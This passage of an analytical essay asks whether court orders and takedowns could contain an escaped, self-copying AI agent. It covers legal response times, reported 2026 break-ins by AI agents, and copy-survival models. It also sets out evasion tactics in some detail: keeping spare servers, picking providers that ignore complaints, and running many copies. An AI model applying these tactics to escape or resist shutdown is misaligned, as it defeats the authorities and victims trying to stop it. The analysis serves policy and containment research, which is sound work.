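None of these figures covers orders to disable a server. They are a fair substitute when the police in B would have to seize the machine as evidence anyway, because the request then passes through the same offices. A 2018 EU regulation that lets one member state have property frozen in another comes closest to setting a deadline for stopping something rather than obtaining data. In urgent cases, the receiving authority has 48 hours to decide and another 48 to act, or four days in all. The regulation covers property used to commit a crime, but it is less clear how it applies to a machine that belongs to an innocent provider. The four days are again the maximum allowed, not how long the process actually takes. The rules on investigation orders set a shorter deadline of 24 hours for decisions on provisional measures, but according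 to the European Commission, these measures only preserve evidence.

Even so, the evidence figures matter to an agent's chances of survival, because investigators need evidence to find the server. An address in a log is only useful while some company still has a record of who was using it. The European Commission's assessment describes a typical case in which an authority gets an address from one company and then asks a second company who was using it at the time. If the first answer takes more than a few days, the second company has probably deleted its records. Slow legal procedures can therefore delay attribution, or make it impossible, long before anyone asks for a shutdown.

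### Faster ways to obtain data

Since 18 August 2026, an authority in one EU state has been able to send an order for data straight to a company in another. The EU e-Evidence Regulation gives the company 10 days to answer, or 8 hours in an emergency. According to the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald's guide *E-Evidence Regulation*, the rules apply in every member state except Denmark and cover cloud computing and other hosting services. A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover. The authority can also order the company to preserve data for 60 days, extendable by 30, while the authority prepares a request.

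This should make tracing an agent considerably faster. Suppose the trail runs through three companies, each of which has to reveal the next. At 10 months per company, the search would take two and a half years, though in practice it would fail much earlier for lack of records. At 10 days per company it would take a month, or a day if the 8-hour limit applies.

The 8-hour limit would probably not apply to the e-mail break-ins. The Regulation defines an emergency as an imminent threat to someone's life, physical integrity or safety, or to infrastructure on which people's lives or safety depend. Theft of private messages does not normally meet that test, though an attack on a hospital might. Logs that show which machines exchanged traffic are more sensitive than a customer's name, so a judge has to approve an order for them. The offence must also generally carry a maximum sentence of at least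 three years or belong to a listed category, and McCann FitzGerald point out that cybercrime is one of these. The company may ask for clarification if the order is incomplete, and the authorities in its own country can refuse some orders, such as those that would manifestly breach fundamental rights.

The Regulation covers a company based outside the EU if it has a significant number of users in the EU or aims its services at EU markets. Such a company must appoint a legal representative in a member state. The Regulation does not cover providers with no such connection, so it does not help if country B and the provider's customers are all outside the EU. It is also too early to say how well companies keep to the deadlines, because the latest SIRIUS figures describe 2024, before the new rules applied.

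Those figures show that large companies can answer quickly when they choose to cooperate. Europol and Eurojust counted 303,289 requests from EU authorities to a sample of companies in 2024, of which 76% succeeded. They also counted 28,608 emergency requests, 32% more than the year before. But Google and Meta received 82% of the total, and both have specialised teams for this work. A small company that rents out servers may have one person who reads complaints. Cooperation was also voluntary in many cases, and the laws of four member states did not allow their authorities to obtain data this way.

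Outside the EU, states hope for faster cooperation under the Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention. It would let an authority ask a foreign company directly for a subscriber's identity, and it would speed up assistance between governments in emergencies, which it too defines by a risk to someone's life or safety. The Protocol needs five ratifications to enter into force. The Council of Europe's *Costa Rica becomes the fourth state to ratify the Second Additional Protocol* (2026) records the most recent, on 15 April. In the SIRIUS report, published in July, the president of Eurojust looked forward to the Protocol's introduction in August 2026, but in November the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* still listed four ratifications among 52 signatories. Since the Protocol takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification,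 it cannot apply before the spring of 2027 unless another state has ratified it since that listing.

Two of the states that have ratified the *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* have made practical preparations for emergency requests, according to their declarations in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Costa Rica will accept these requests directly at a 24-hour contact point, with a copy to its central authority. Hungary will accept them at an international cooperation centre in its national police headquarters. Both arrangements let emergency requests bypass a ministry, where ordinary requests can wait for weeks.

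The Regulation and the Protocol let authorities obtain data, such as a customer's name or a server's connection records, but neither gives them the power to switch a server off.

### Orders from a court that can bind the provider

If a court in A can bind the provider wherever the machine is, no foreign court needs to recognize the order, and r is zero. Courts can also issue orders quickly. A US federal judge may issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm, and such an order normally lasts up to 14 days. The High Court in London keeps a judge on duty at night and at weekends for urgent applications. Legislation sometimes requires companies to act even faster. An EU rule, for example, gives hosting services one hour to remove terrorist content after an order. Preparing the evidence for an urgent application may well take longer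 than the hearing.

A court in B can issue an urgent order against a provider that has no connection with A. A victim or an affected company can hire lawyers in B and apply directly, without a request from A's government. This is expensive, and the applicant needs a ground for the claim in B's law, but it takes about as long as an urgent application at home, plus the time to find a lawyer and translate the evidence. For a large company with offices in many countries, the whole process could take a few days.

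The police in B can also open their own case. A tip from police in A is enough to start one, and they can then use their ordinary powers against a server in B without having to recognise a foreign order. The Council of Europe found in 2014 that police forces exchanged information about cybercrime 10 to 50 times as often as states used mutual legal assistance. Information obtained this way often could not serve as evidence in a trial, which is a serious drawback for a prosecutor seeking a conviction but matters much less when the aim is to disable a server.

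The Budapest Convention expressly allows one state to send another such information without being asked. Ten states, among them Belgium, Norway and the United States, told the Council of Europe that information received this way had led them to open investigations. Germany reported exchanges every day and Switzerland sent five to ten items a week, whereas France, Japan and the Netherlands used the provision rarely or never. These answers are more than a decade old. They cover information sharing in general and do not show how many servers the police have disabled through this route, or how fast.

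The obvious weakness is that everything depends on B's cooperation. Its police may be overworked, have no specialists on duty, or see no reason to spend time on a server whose victims all live abroad. If B's government is hostile to A or indifferent, a tip will achieve nothing and a formal request may also fail. The agent in the invented case would be fairly safe in such a country as long as its provider did not object.

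"Weeks or more" is therefore a poor summary. A formal request to a country outside the EU takes months, according to the available figures, and an unwilling state may never act on it. But the legal steps can take only hours or days if a court in A can bind the provider or an authority in B is ready to use its own powers. A more accurate version of Premise 2 would be that an order takes months when the authorities in B act only on formal request, and that it is uncertain whether they will act sooner. This version still supports the argument, but only for agents that use a provider outside the reach of A's courts, in a country that is slow to help.

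### Whether the law is the slowest stage

In this argument, the legal order is the main source of delay. Three incidents from 2026 involving AI agents give some idea of how long the earlier stages can take. They are OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, an incident at the online portal of Medicare (Australia's public health insurance scheme), and the breaches of three organisations by Anthropic's models. The dates for the Hugging Face break-in come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, and those for the breaches by Anthropic's models come from Anthropic's disclosure.

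| Incident | Act | Discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | The Australian government learned of it on 10 September |
| Anthropic's breaches | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, by Anthropic |

The Hugging Face case is the only one with separate dates for discovery and attribution. The victim made the attack public five days after it began, and OpenAI took four more days to conclude that its own agents had probably carried it out. The first two stages therefore took nine days, even though OpenAI had records of what its agents had done.

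In the Medicare case, 84 days passed before the government heard of the incident. Anthropic's earliest breach came to light at least three months after it happened. Both intervals end at disclosure, and a company may have known for some time before that, so they are upper limits on the time to discovery. The difference between discovery and disclosure hardly matters for the authorities' response, because a prosecutor cannot ask for an order before hearing of the incident, whether it went unnoticed or unreported.

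The table below compares these delays with the legal ones. It uses the 9 days of the Hugging Face case and the 84 days of the Medicare case as the time before anyone seeks an order. It then adds one day for an urgent domestic order, 120 days for a European Investigation Order (the legal limit), or 300 days for mutual legal assistance (the average of 10 months). The totals leave out the time to carry out the order, which is a matter of minutes. The percentages are the legal share of each total.

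| Time before an order is sought | Urgent domestic order | European Investigation Order | Mutual legal assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 10% | 93% | 97% |
| 84 days | 1% | 59% | 78% |

The legal process takes up a small part of the response time when an urgent domestic order is available. It is the slowest stage when the case has to go through mutual legal assistance, the formal route between states, even if it takes twelve weeks to notice the harm.

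The table combines measured intervals, legal limits and an old average, so the contrast between the columns matters more than the exact percentages. It also lists discovery and legal delay separately, although a slow answer to a data request lengthens attribution. If investigators had to go through several foreign companies to find the server, some of the time recorded as attribution would be legal delay. The Hugging Face case and Anthropic's breaches include no such delay, because OpenAI and Anthropic could search their own records.

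This is also the main reason the incidents are an uncertain guide to software that nobody controls. An escaped agent on a rented server leaves no such records with its developer, so its victims or the provider would have to notice it from the outside, and a breach that left no visible damage might never be discovered.

An escaped agent could be easier to deal with in one respect. OpenAI spent four days establishing whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, but a server can be disabled without knowing whose agent is running on it. The address in the victim's logs may be enough, if it belongs to that server and not to another machine the agent went through.

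The speed of discovery at Hugging Face may not be typical either. A technology company with its own security staff is much better able to spot an intruder than several hundred people whose mail an agent is secretly reading. The three incidents also include only break-ins that somebody discovered. Any break-in that has gone unnoticed since the spring of 2026 already has a longer discovery time than all three.

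## When faster redeployment defeats enforcement

According to Premise 3, disabling one server achieves little if a substitute starts before the next order. The argument's conclusion is that case-by-case orders cannot contain the software. Two simple models help test these claims. They are illustrations rather than forecasts, and most of their numbers are assumptions.

### One server at a time

Suppose the agent uses a single server, does harm on it from the moment it starts, and looks for another only after losing it. Let T be the response time and r the replacement time (r no longer stands for recognition abroad). The agent then alternates between T hours online and r hours offline, so it is online for a share

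T/(T + r)

of the time. The table gives this share for three replacement times. Ten minutes is plausible for a small model and a funded account, and a day for an agent that has to wait while a provider's staff examine its documents.

| Response time | Replacement in 10 minutes | Replacement in 1 hour | Replacement in 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 97% |
| 8 hours | 98% | 89% | 25% |
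| 30 minutes | 75% | 33% | 2% |

If replacing a server takes an hour, cutting the authorities' response time from ten months to 30 days lowers the share of time the agent is online only from 99.99% to 99.9%. To keep it offline at least half the time, the authorities would have to respond at least as fast as the agent replaces its server. Lengthening the replacement time may be easier. If the authorities need eight hours to respond, an identity check that delays each new server by a day reduces the agent's time online to 25%. Without the check, they would have to respond within 20 minutes to reach 25%.

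If the agent starts a substitute in advance, there is no gap between servers. The replacement time is zero, so T/(T + 0) = 1 for any T. The agent must keep a spare ready, and if servers last only T hours and take r hours to prepare, it needs about r/T of them in preparation at any time. That means two if the response time is 30 minutes and preparation takes an hour. With a response time of 30 days, the agent has plenty of time to prepare one spare. The authorities will also find it hard to justify disabling a spare before the agent has done any harm with it.

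Premise 3 is therefore right about time online, but the formula leaves out how many servers the agent uses. If replacing a server takes one hour, the agent needs about 12 servers a year when each lasts 30 days and about 970 when each lasts eight hours. The formula also assumes that every replacement succeeds. An agent that relies on one server at a time shuts down permanently the first time a replacement fails.

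### Many copies

An agent can guard against such a failure by running several copies. Suppose each copy starts new copies at an average rate b of 0.1 per day, or one every ten days, and defenders find and remove each copy at an average rate d of 1/30 per day, so a copy lasts 30 days on average. Each copy then starts an average of b/d = 3 others during its lifetime, and the population tends to grow.

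Growth is likely in this case but not certain, because defenders may remove the first copy before it has started another. Let q be the probability that one copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. The next thing to happen to the copy is either its removal, with probability d/(b + d), or the start of a new copy, with probability b/(b + d). After a new start there are two copies, and the descendants of both must disappear, which has probability q² if their fates are independent. Therefore

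q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b. If b is at most d, then d/b is at least 1, so q must be 1 and extinction is certain. If b is greater than d, the correct solution is the smaller one, d/b, because the probability of extinction within a given number of generations starts at zero and rises with each generation but never passes d/b. One copy therefore founds a lasting population with probability 1 − d/b.

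The following table keeps b at one new copy every ten days and varies only the time to removal.

| Average time to removal | Chance that one copy founds a lasting population | Doubling time of the average population |
|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 97% | 7 days |
| 30 days | 67% | 10 days |
| 12 days | 17% | 42 days |
| 8 days | 0% | None; it shrinks |

Unlike in the single-server model, a faster response makes a large difference here even when it is still much slower than replacement. The threshold is ten days, the average time a copy takes to start another. An agent that can replace a lost server within an hour but seldom starts additional copies may still die out if the response takes a week. The conclusion that case-by-case orders cannot contain the software is therefore too strong in general. It is plausible for formal requests that take ten months, because an agent would need to start only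 one copy in that time to stay above the threshold.

A defence that ensures extinction may still allow considerable harm. When b is less than d, one copy leads on average to d/(d − b) copies, counting itself. In the example, this is five copies if removal takes eight days and two if it takes five. Extinction is less likely when there are more copies at the start. If removal takes 30 days, each copy's line has a one-in-three chance of dying out, so the lines of three independent copies all die out in only one case in 27.

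### Providers that never respond

So far, every provider eventually removes a copy. Now let a share p of new copies land with providers that never respond, whether because they are unwilling, because their government will not act or because nobody reads their mail. A copy there lasts as long as the agent pays for it, so its line cannot die out. For a copy that starts at a responsive provider, the equation becomes

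(b + d) q = d + b(1 − p) q²

because a new start leads to extinction only if the new copy is also at a responsive provider.

| Average removal time at responsive providers | Share that never respond | Chance that one copy founds a lasting population |
|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 0% | 0% |
| 8 days | 5% | 11% |
| 4 days | 5% | 3% |
| 1 day | 5% | 0.5% |

The share of providers that respond can matter more than their average speed. If all providers take eight days to respond, the software is certain to die out, but if 95% take one day and the rest never respond, it may survive. A single copy that picks its provider at random has only a small chance of founding a lasting population, but with a hundred such copies, the chance that at least one does is 42%. An agent that records which of its servers lasted longest could choose providers much better than chance.

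Faster removal still limits the damage. Suppose one copy survives at an unresponsive provider and keeps starting new copies at responsive providers. On average, four other copies will be running alongside it if removal takes eight days, but only about one-ninth of a copy if removal takes one day.

### Removal one by one and all together

The timing of removals also matters. If 20 copies each start another every ten days, they initially add two copies a day. If the authorities disable two a day, the average number stays at 20. If they disable three a day, eliminating every copy takes about 11 days and 33 removals, because the remaining copies keep multiplying. If they disable all 20 in the same hour, they need only 20 removals.

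But the authorities must first find every copy, and the copies they have already found keep doing harm while they search. If they have an independent 95% chance of finding each of the 20 copies, they find them all only 36% of the time. Any copy they miss has a two-thirds chance of restarting the population if they return to removing copies in 30 days.

Investigators can avoid searching for each copy if all the copies depend on one thing, such as an account that several lightweight agents use to query a commercial model. Copies that run their own weights don't need such an account, though they may share a wallet or a place where they store their notes.

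### A self-spreading program

Earlier research on worms, programs that spread from computer to computer without human help, reached similar results. In July 2001 the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours. In the 2003 paper *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues used data from that outbreak to simulate how quickly a defence would have to react. They assumed a hypothetical, ideal defence that covered the entire internet and ran each simulation at least 100 times. They counted the defence as successful if, with 95% certainty, no more than 1% of vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours.

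The researchers compared two kinds of defence against the worm. One blocked the address of each infected machine some time after its infection, and worked only if the delay was less than 20 minutes. The other recognised the worm's content and blocked every copy once it had identified the first. It still worked with a delay of up to two hours.

The 20-minute figure is another form of the threshold b = d. Each infected machine in the simulation contacted ten random addresses per second. Of about 4.3 billion addresses, 360,000 belonged to vulnerable machines, so an infected machine found a vulnerable one about every 20 minutes. Blocking it sooner kept the average number of new infections per machine below one. Moore and colleagues cite earlier work by Kephart and White on computer viruses, which also found that limited defences succeed below a critical rate of infection, but they thought worms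 spread too fast for most of the assumptions behind such thresholds to be realistic.

The simulations with incomplete coverage are more relevant to providers abroad. The researchers placed about 339,000 vulnerable machines on a map of the internet's real connections in July 2001. They gave the content filter two hours to react, which had been fast enough with full coverage. With filters around the customers of 75% of networks, the worm still infected more than a quarter of the machines. With filters at the 40 best-connected networks, which carry other networks' traffic, it infected less than 5%.

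Filters at the 100 best-connected networks could not contain a worm ten times as fast as Code-Red. They covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, but however quickly they reacted, the worm still reached at least 18% of the machines because it could keep spreading through the uncovered paths. Filtering at 100 large networks was still much more effective than filtering at over 5,000 ordinary ones.

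The comparison with rented servers has limits. Code-Red ran on infected machines, which cost nothing and did not have to be powerful. Filtering also blocks traffic, whereas a provider can shut down the machine itself. The content filter relied on all copies looking alike, and the researchers expected it to do no better than blocking individual addresses against a worm that changed its form each time. Air and colleagues report that the copies in their 2026 experiments differed in their file locations, start-up programs and settings. Defenders would therefore need to find another feature that all the copies share before they could block them together.

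### Fraudulent websites

Phishing websites imitate a bank or shop to collect visitors' passwords. They resemble an agent's servers more closely than Code-Red did, because people deliberately replace lost sites. Moore and Clayton (*Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, 2007) checked several thousand of them twice an hour for eight weeks that year. (Tyler Moore is not the David Moore who led the worm study.) The 1,695 ordinary sites lasted 62 hours on average after someone reported them. Half were gone within 20 hours, but the longest-lived remained for over 17 weeks.

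These times leave out the period before the first report, so the full response times were longer. But the researchers could not count sites that had vanished before their first check, so the average is too high for all reported sites.

The rock-phish gang ran its fake bank websites on a pool of hijacked machines and switched to another whenever it lost one. On days when the gang lost more machines, it also added more (correlation 0.74), and Moore and Clayton suggest that it may have automated this. The correlation was only 0.34 for domain names, which cost money and which the gang probably chose by hand. Defenders constantly removed machines and names, but at least two machines and one name were working at every point but one in the eight weeks. This is good evidence for premise 3, at least for criminals who do not pay for their machines.

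The exception came near the start, when the machines that translated the gang's domain names into network addresses went down. Every site relied on them, so all the sites failed together, which the constant removal of individual machines had not achieved. The gang soon recovered, however, so even a complete outage is not necessarily permanent.

The clearest evidence on coverage comes from a study of two brands owned by one internet company. In *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, Moore and Clayton (2008) compared the company's own list of fake sites with reports they had collected from many sources. In January 2008 they found 395 sites on free web-hosting services. The 240 that the company knew about lasted 4.3 hours on average, and the 155 it had missed lasted 114.7 hours. Sites on hijacked machines lasted an average of 3.5 hours if the company knew about them and about 104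 hours if it didn't.

The 155 missed sites were 39% of the 395 total but accounted for about 95% of the hours online. The company missed them because it did not know about them, not because providers refused to act. If it had instantly removed every site it knew about, the average time online would have fallen only from 47.6 to 45 hours. If it had known about the missed sites and removed them as fast as the rest, the average would have been 4.3 hours.

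Other companies had the same problem. *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that the firms banks hired to remove fake sites believed they did so within a few hours, but measurements showed that the sites lasted a few days on average. Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers* gives part of the explanation. When two of the firms let Moore compare their lists, more than a third of the pages imitating banks were unknown to the firm responsible for removing them. Not knowing about a site added about five days to its life, according to a CircleID (2008) report on a talk about the research. A later post on Light Blue Touchpaper (2009) adds that the firms refused to share their lists with one another.

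All these removals were voluntary, so they do not show how fast compulsory orders work. Moore and Clayton found that police and courts very rarely took part in removing phishing sites, although the bank, the site and the removal firm were often in three different countries. Websites with images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal in most countries, stayed up for an average of 30 days in 2007. A British hotline passed reports of foreign sites to the authorities or to a partner hotline in the country concerned. The researchers attribute most differences in removal time to how strongly the requesting party wants the site removed.

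Their comparison of sites on fast-flux networks supports this explanation. These networks spread a website over many hijacked machines and switch between them, sometimes every 20 minutes. Phishing domains on them lasted 96 hours on average, but an illegal online pharmacy's domains lasted over eight weeks. Both used the same kind of hosting, so the pharmacy probably survived longer because hardly anyone was trying to remove it. An agent that robs a bank's customers might therefore lose its servers much sooner than one that harms people who have nobody to act for them.

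The figures are nearly 20 years old, and companies' procedures have changed since. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), who study the content of phishing sites and what happens to them after detection, note that two earlier studies of timing did not establish why sites come down. The old averages are not reliable estimates of d today, but missed sites would again dominate the total wherever defenders overlook a large share of sites, because that result follows from simple arithmetic.

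### Thirteen thousand copies in twelve hours

The most dramatic estimate of how fast AI agents can copy themselves comes from a public simulator that Palisade Research built alongside its 2026 experiments. The Decoder reports that the simulator uses the measured copying times and success rates, lets each copy make further copies, and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. With the results for Claude Opus 4.6, it projected 13,000 copies in 12 hours. Palisade's researchers call this an upper limit rather than a realistic baseline, because the test machines had weak defences and the agents knew which ones to attack.

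Growth from one copy to 13,000 in 12 hours means doubling about every 53 minutes. The many-copies model gives roughly this rate if b is 0.8 per hour and d is zero. The result therefore follows almost directly from assuming that copying takes less than an hour and that nothing interferes. In that model, removing copies within an hour on average would stop the growth, while removing them in ten days would barely slow it. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant that put the median time companies took to detect an intrusion at ten days.

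Another reason to treat the number as a ceiling is that the copies Opus installed ran Qwen3.5-122B, a much less capable model. If the simulator gives every copy Opus's success rate, it overstates how fast later generations could spread.

Running 13,000 copies is even less realistic on rented servers. Each copy of this Qwen model needs two processors, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour according to Air and colleagues. An agent would have to find 26,000 available processors and pay $65,000 to $104,000 an hour.

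### Money, processors and traces

Money also limits b in more ordinary cases, since a copy that cannot pay for another server cannot start one. At the assumed price of $3 per processor per hour, $8,800 a month pays for four copies of a model that needs one processor each. If the number of copies is capped, the software is certain to die out eventually, because defenders will at some point happen to remove every copy before a replacement starts, so the question is how long this takes.

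In the worked example, with a new copy every ten days and removal in 30 days, a population that starts with four copies and cannot exceed four lasts about 17 months on average. If removal takes eight days, it lasts about four weeks. If removal takes 30 days but the agent can afford ten copies, at $22,000 a month, the average is nearly 400 years. That last figure is not a realistic forecast, because it depends on the copies failing independently for centuries, but it does show that a modest increase in income can more than offset the effect of a somewhat faster court.

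The scarcity of processors also limits where a large model can run. An agent that needs 13 processors in one machine or cluster can use far fewer providers than one that needs a single processor, and many of the suitable providers are large companies with offices in several countries. A small provider that never answers complaints cannot run such an agent without suitable hardware, though it could still store the agent's weights or host a light agent. Air and colleagues, discussing hijacked servers, also think that finding machines with suitable processors is probably the main bottleneck.

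Each move also carries a risk that the first model ignores. The agent may fail to set up the new server, or a payment may lead investigators to its other accounts. Suppose each move has a 5% chance of an error or trace that ends the whole operation. The agent then gets through 20 servers on average. If replacing a server takes one hour, the operation lasts about 20 months on average when the authorities take 30 days to disable each server, but only seven and a half days when they take eight hours. In the faster case, the agent is online 89% of the time until the operation ends, so high uptime does not necessarily mean that enforcement is failing.

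Moves become more dangerous in this way only if investigators compare accounts, payments and addresses across providers. A removal firm that keeps its list to itself withholds some of that information. A provider that deletes a server without saving its records may destroy the best clue to the next one. Unusual processor use may also give an agent away, but Air and colleagues point out that servers running AI models are common.

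Losing a server can also interrupt the harm even if the software survives, depending on what the agent was doing. An agent that has stolen passwords can go on reading people's mail from a new server almost at once. But if it runs a fake bank website and has sent the link to thousands of people, anyone who clicks on it after the shutdown is safe unless the agent also controls the domain name and can point it at the new server.

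When the harm takes time to set up on each server, the productive share of the time is (T − s)/(T + r), where T is how long a server lasts, s is the set-up time (shorter than T) and r is the replacement time. With six hours of set-up and one hour of replacement, the share is 99% when servers last 30 days and 22% when they last eight hours. Phishing is a real case in which harm grows with time. Using usage records from 20 sites, Moore and Clayton estimated that a typical site caught 18 victims if it was removed within a day and about eight more for each further day. They concluded that even slow removal reduces the damage, though the fraudsters moved on to new sites.

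### What the models need and nobody has measured

Several inputs to both models are unknown. Tests have measured how fast agents copy themselves to prepared machines, but not the copying rate b for an agent that has to satisfy real providers and earn the money to pay them. The removal rate d is also unknown for rented servers abroad, because the legal figures mostly concern evidence and the phishing figures concern websites that companies removed voluntarily. It is also unclear what share of providers would never respond, and how many of those have processors that could run a capable model.

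The least certain assumption may be that copies succeed or fail independently. Copies of one agent run the same model and are likely to make the same mistakes, so a provider that learns to recognise one may catch them all. The calculations that favour the agent, from the three starting copies to the nearly 400 years, would then greatly overstate its chances. But copies can also share what they learn, and once one has found a provider that ignores complaints, the others may move there.

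## Standing orders that cover servers not yet identified

Whenever an agent moves to a new server, the authorities may have to repeat every legal stage. A standing order is meant to avoid this by also covering servers or domains that they identify later. Such orders already exist against pirate football streams and hacking groups, whose operators replace lost servers or domains much as an agent might.

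### What the order settles in advance

An ordinary injunction tells a particular party what to do or not to do. If it lists servers or domains, adding a new one usually means applying to the court again. Microsoft had this problem with three defendants in Vietnam, who used bots to get past tests meant to block bots and created hundreds of millions of fraudulent e-mail accounts. According to Cahill (2024), the law firm that represented Microsoft, the defendants violated the court's first injunction, and the company had to obtain a supplementary one in July 2024.

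US courts let a claimant sue "John Does" when it does not know who is responsible. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause re Preliminary Injunction* (2020), for instance, was directed at two unknown people controlling a computer network. An order against unnamed defendants may still apply only to a fixed list of domains, so it does not necessarily cover servers identified later.

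A standing order requires a company to act, whereas a warrant for many computers permits officers to search or seize them. Since 2016, a single US warrant has been able to cover hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. Officers normally have at most 14 days to carry it out, so such a warrant suits one large operation better than a long pursuit.

The judge will not see each new entry on the list, so a standing order has to describe the target in terms that somebody else can apply. It also has to set out who may add entries and on what proof, how people listed by mistake can get off the list, which companies must act, and when their duty ends. A vaguer description shifts more of the decision from the judge to whoever keeps the list.

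### Football streams in England

In the High Court of Justice's *The Football Association Premier League Limited v British Telecommunications PLC* (2017), Mr Justice Arnold explained why he had ordered Britain's six main retail internet access providers to block servers that carried pirate streams of Premier League matches. The League faced much the same difficulty as the court in country A. Almost all the companies hosting the servers were offshore, their customers often registered anonymously, and many hosts ignored complaints or responded after the match had finished. The order therefore applied to the access providers, which connect British viewers to the servers, rather than to the hosts.

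During a match, a contractor working for the League searches for pirate streams and compares them with the real broadcast using software. If the pictures are the same, the contractor notes the server's address and applies the order's three criteria. One is secret because pirates could use it to avoid being blocked. The other two require the League and its contractor to reasonably believe that the server's sole or predominant purpose is to give access to pirate streams of the matches, and to have no reason to believe that it has any other substantial use. The access providers receive the address almost at once, without a judge reviewing it, and some of them block it automatically.

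Several safeguards limited how long a mistake could last. The blocks applied only during live matches. The list started afresh every week, so an address dropped off unless the contractor saw it streaming again. The order ran from 18 March to 22 May 2017, after which the League had to return and show how it had worked. Hosting companies had to receive a notice in any week when one of their addresses was on the list. Hosting companies, the servers' operators and the access providers' customers could all ask the court to change or cancel the order.

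None of the access providers opposed the order. BT and Sky had paid for the right to show the matches, so they had a reason to want the order. Arnold held that the providers' agreement was not enough, because the order affected people who were not in court, so he examined for himself whether it was proportionate.

In those nine weeks the access providers blocked more than 5,000 addresses, according to the Premier League (2017). When the League asked the High Court of Justice for another season of blocking, Arnold found in *The Football Association Premier League Ltd v British Telecommunications Plc* (2018) that the blocking had been "very effective" and that checks had turned up no wrongly blocked servers. Because people had tried to get round the blocking, he allowed a short delay before hosts were notified. Plusnet's *Premier League football blocking* (2025), a notice from one of the six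 companies, gives the end of the 2026/27 season as the current expiry date.

Judges have since adjusted these orders. The High Court of Justice's *Union Des Associations Européennes De Football v British Telecommunications Plc* (2017) added a fourth criterion to guard further against blocking innocent servers. In the High Court of Justice's *Sky UK Ltd v British Telecommunications Plc* (2023), the broadcaster asked to choose when the blocks would apply, up to an overall limit. The judge agreed but gave it four months instead of the twelve it wanted, because the effects were hard to predict. According to Echo Live's *UEFA granted extension of illegal streaming blocking order*, an Irish judge who extended a similar order said there had been a minuscule number of complaints, all unfounded.

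This is a good record, but nearly all the evidence comes from the applicants, and the lists are secret. The owner of an innocent website blocked for two hours on a Saturday might never find out why, let alone go to the High Court. The orders are also "effective" in the sense that access providers blocked the listed servers, which does not necessarily stop piracy. Arnold cited research on the blocking of 53 pirate sites in 2014, which found that British visits to those sites fell by 90% but piracy among the affected users fell by only 22%, presumably because many of them went to other sites.

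### Piracy Shield in Italy

Italy's system has a strict deadline and fewer checks. Under Piracy Shield, which began operating in February 2024, authorised rights holders enter addresses and domain names on a platform run by the communications regulator, AGCOM, and internet access providers must block them within 30 minutes. Rights holders must attach evidence of the piracy, which the platform stores, but neither AGCOM nor the access providers examine it before the block takes effect.

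Pekic's *Italy* (2026) puts the total by January 2026 at over 65,000 domain names and about 14,000 addresses. Calcio e Finanza's *Pirateria, in poco più di due anni oscurati 139mila siti* (2026) reports the economy minister's figure of 139,000 websites blocked by the end of August, or about 147 a day since the start.

AGCOM does not publish the list. In *90th Minute*, Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues studied a leaked copy and checked it against look-up pages run by AGCOM and an Italian access provider. By June 2025 the list had included 10,918 addresses, of which 98.6% were still blocked, although only about half still responded when the researchers contacted them. The researchers found that the blocks were still affecting 510 working websites unrelated to streaming and had earlier affected another 665. The owners included a car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery. Both counts are minimums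 because the researchers could only classify sites that still responded. The affected domains, including some they could not classify, had been affected for about 320 days on average.

131 addresses, or 1.2% of the list, caused 508 of the 510 current errors. A few addresses can cause this many errors because many websites may share one address. Addresses also change hands. The researchers found 453 that were leased out after being blocked, and AGCOM had released only two of them. A Portuguese hosting company rented one blocked address in Germany, lost its e-mail contact with Italian customers and asked for a replacement without ever learning the reason. AGCOM had taken more than half of the domain names off the list, but probably to make room on a full platform rather than to correct mistakes.

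Some errors were much larger. In the platform's first month, a block on one address belonging to Cloudflare, an American company that carries traffic for many websites, cut Italian users off from more than 40,000 sites. At 18:56 on 19 October 2024, a rights holder submitted a domain name that Google Drive and YouTube depended on. Both services were blocked in Italy for several hours, and the effects lasted into the next day because other computers had stored the false information. Under the 30-minute deadline, mistaken entries take effect as quickly as correct ones. The list also once included an address that Telecom Italia used to display the notice that a site had been blocked.

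It is also unclear how much Piracy Shield hinders the pirates. Of the 6,630 blocked domain names that Sommese and colleagues could follow, 4,039 later pointed to at least one address that was not on the list. Ordinary websites change addresses too, so this figure probably overstates deliberate evasion.

AGCOM's dispute with Cloudflare is about who has to obey its blocking orders. In February 2025 AGCOM ordered the company to block listed domain names and addresses in its own services, including a public directory that translates domain names into addresses. Cloudflare did not comply, and AGCOM fined it about €14 million, or 1% of its worldwide turnover. The company appealed on 8 March 2026. *Standing up for the open Internet*, written for Cloudflare by Nemeroff and Terrell, objects that private companies decide what to block, that nobody hears the website's owner first, and that there is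 no effective redress.

On 17 July 2026 the administrative court for Lazio, the region around Rome, upheld the fine, which Punto Informatico's *Prima vittoria di AGCOM* called the regulator's first victory. According to TecnoAndroid's *Piracy Shield, il TAR estende i blocchi a VPN e DNS esteri*, the court approved orders that update automatically when pirates change address, and held that AGCOM may direct them at companies anywhere in the world because the harm occurs in Italy. Cloudflare announced a further appeal the next day. In its statement, reported in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*, the company maintains that the system conflicts with the EU's Digital Services Act, an argument the Lazio court had rejected.

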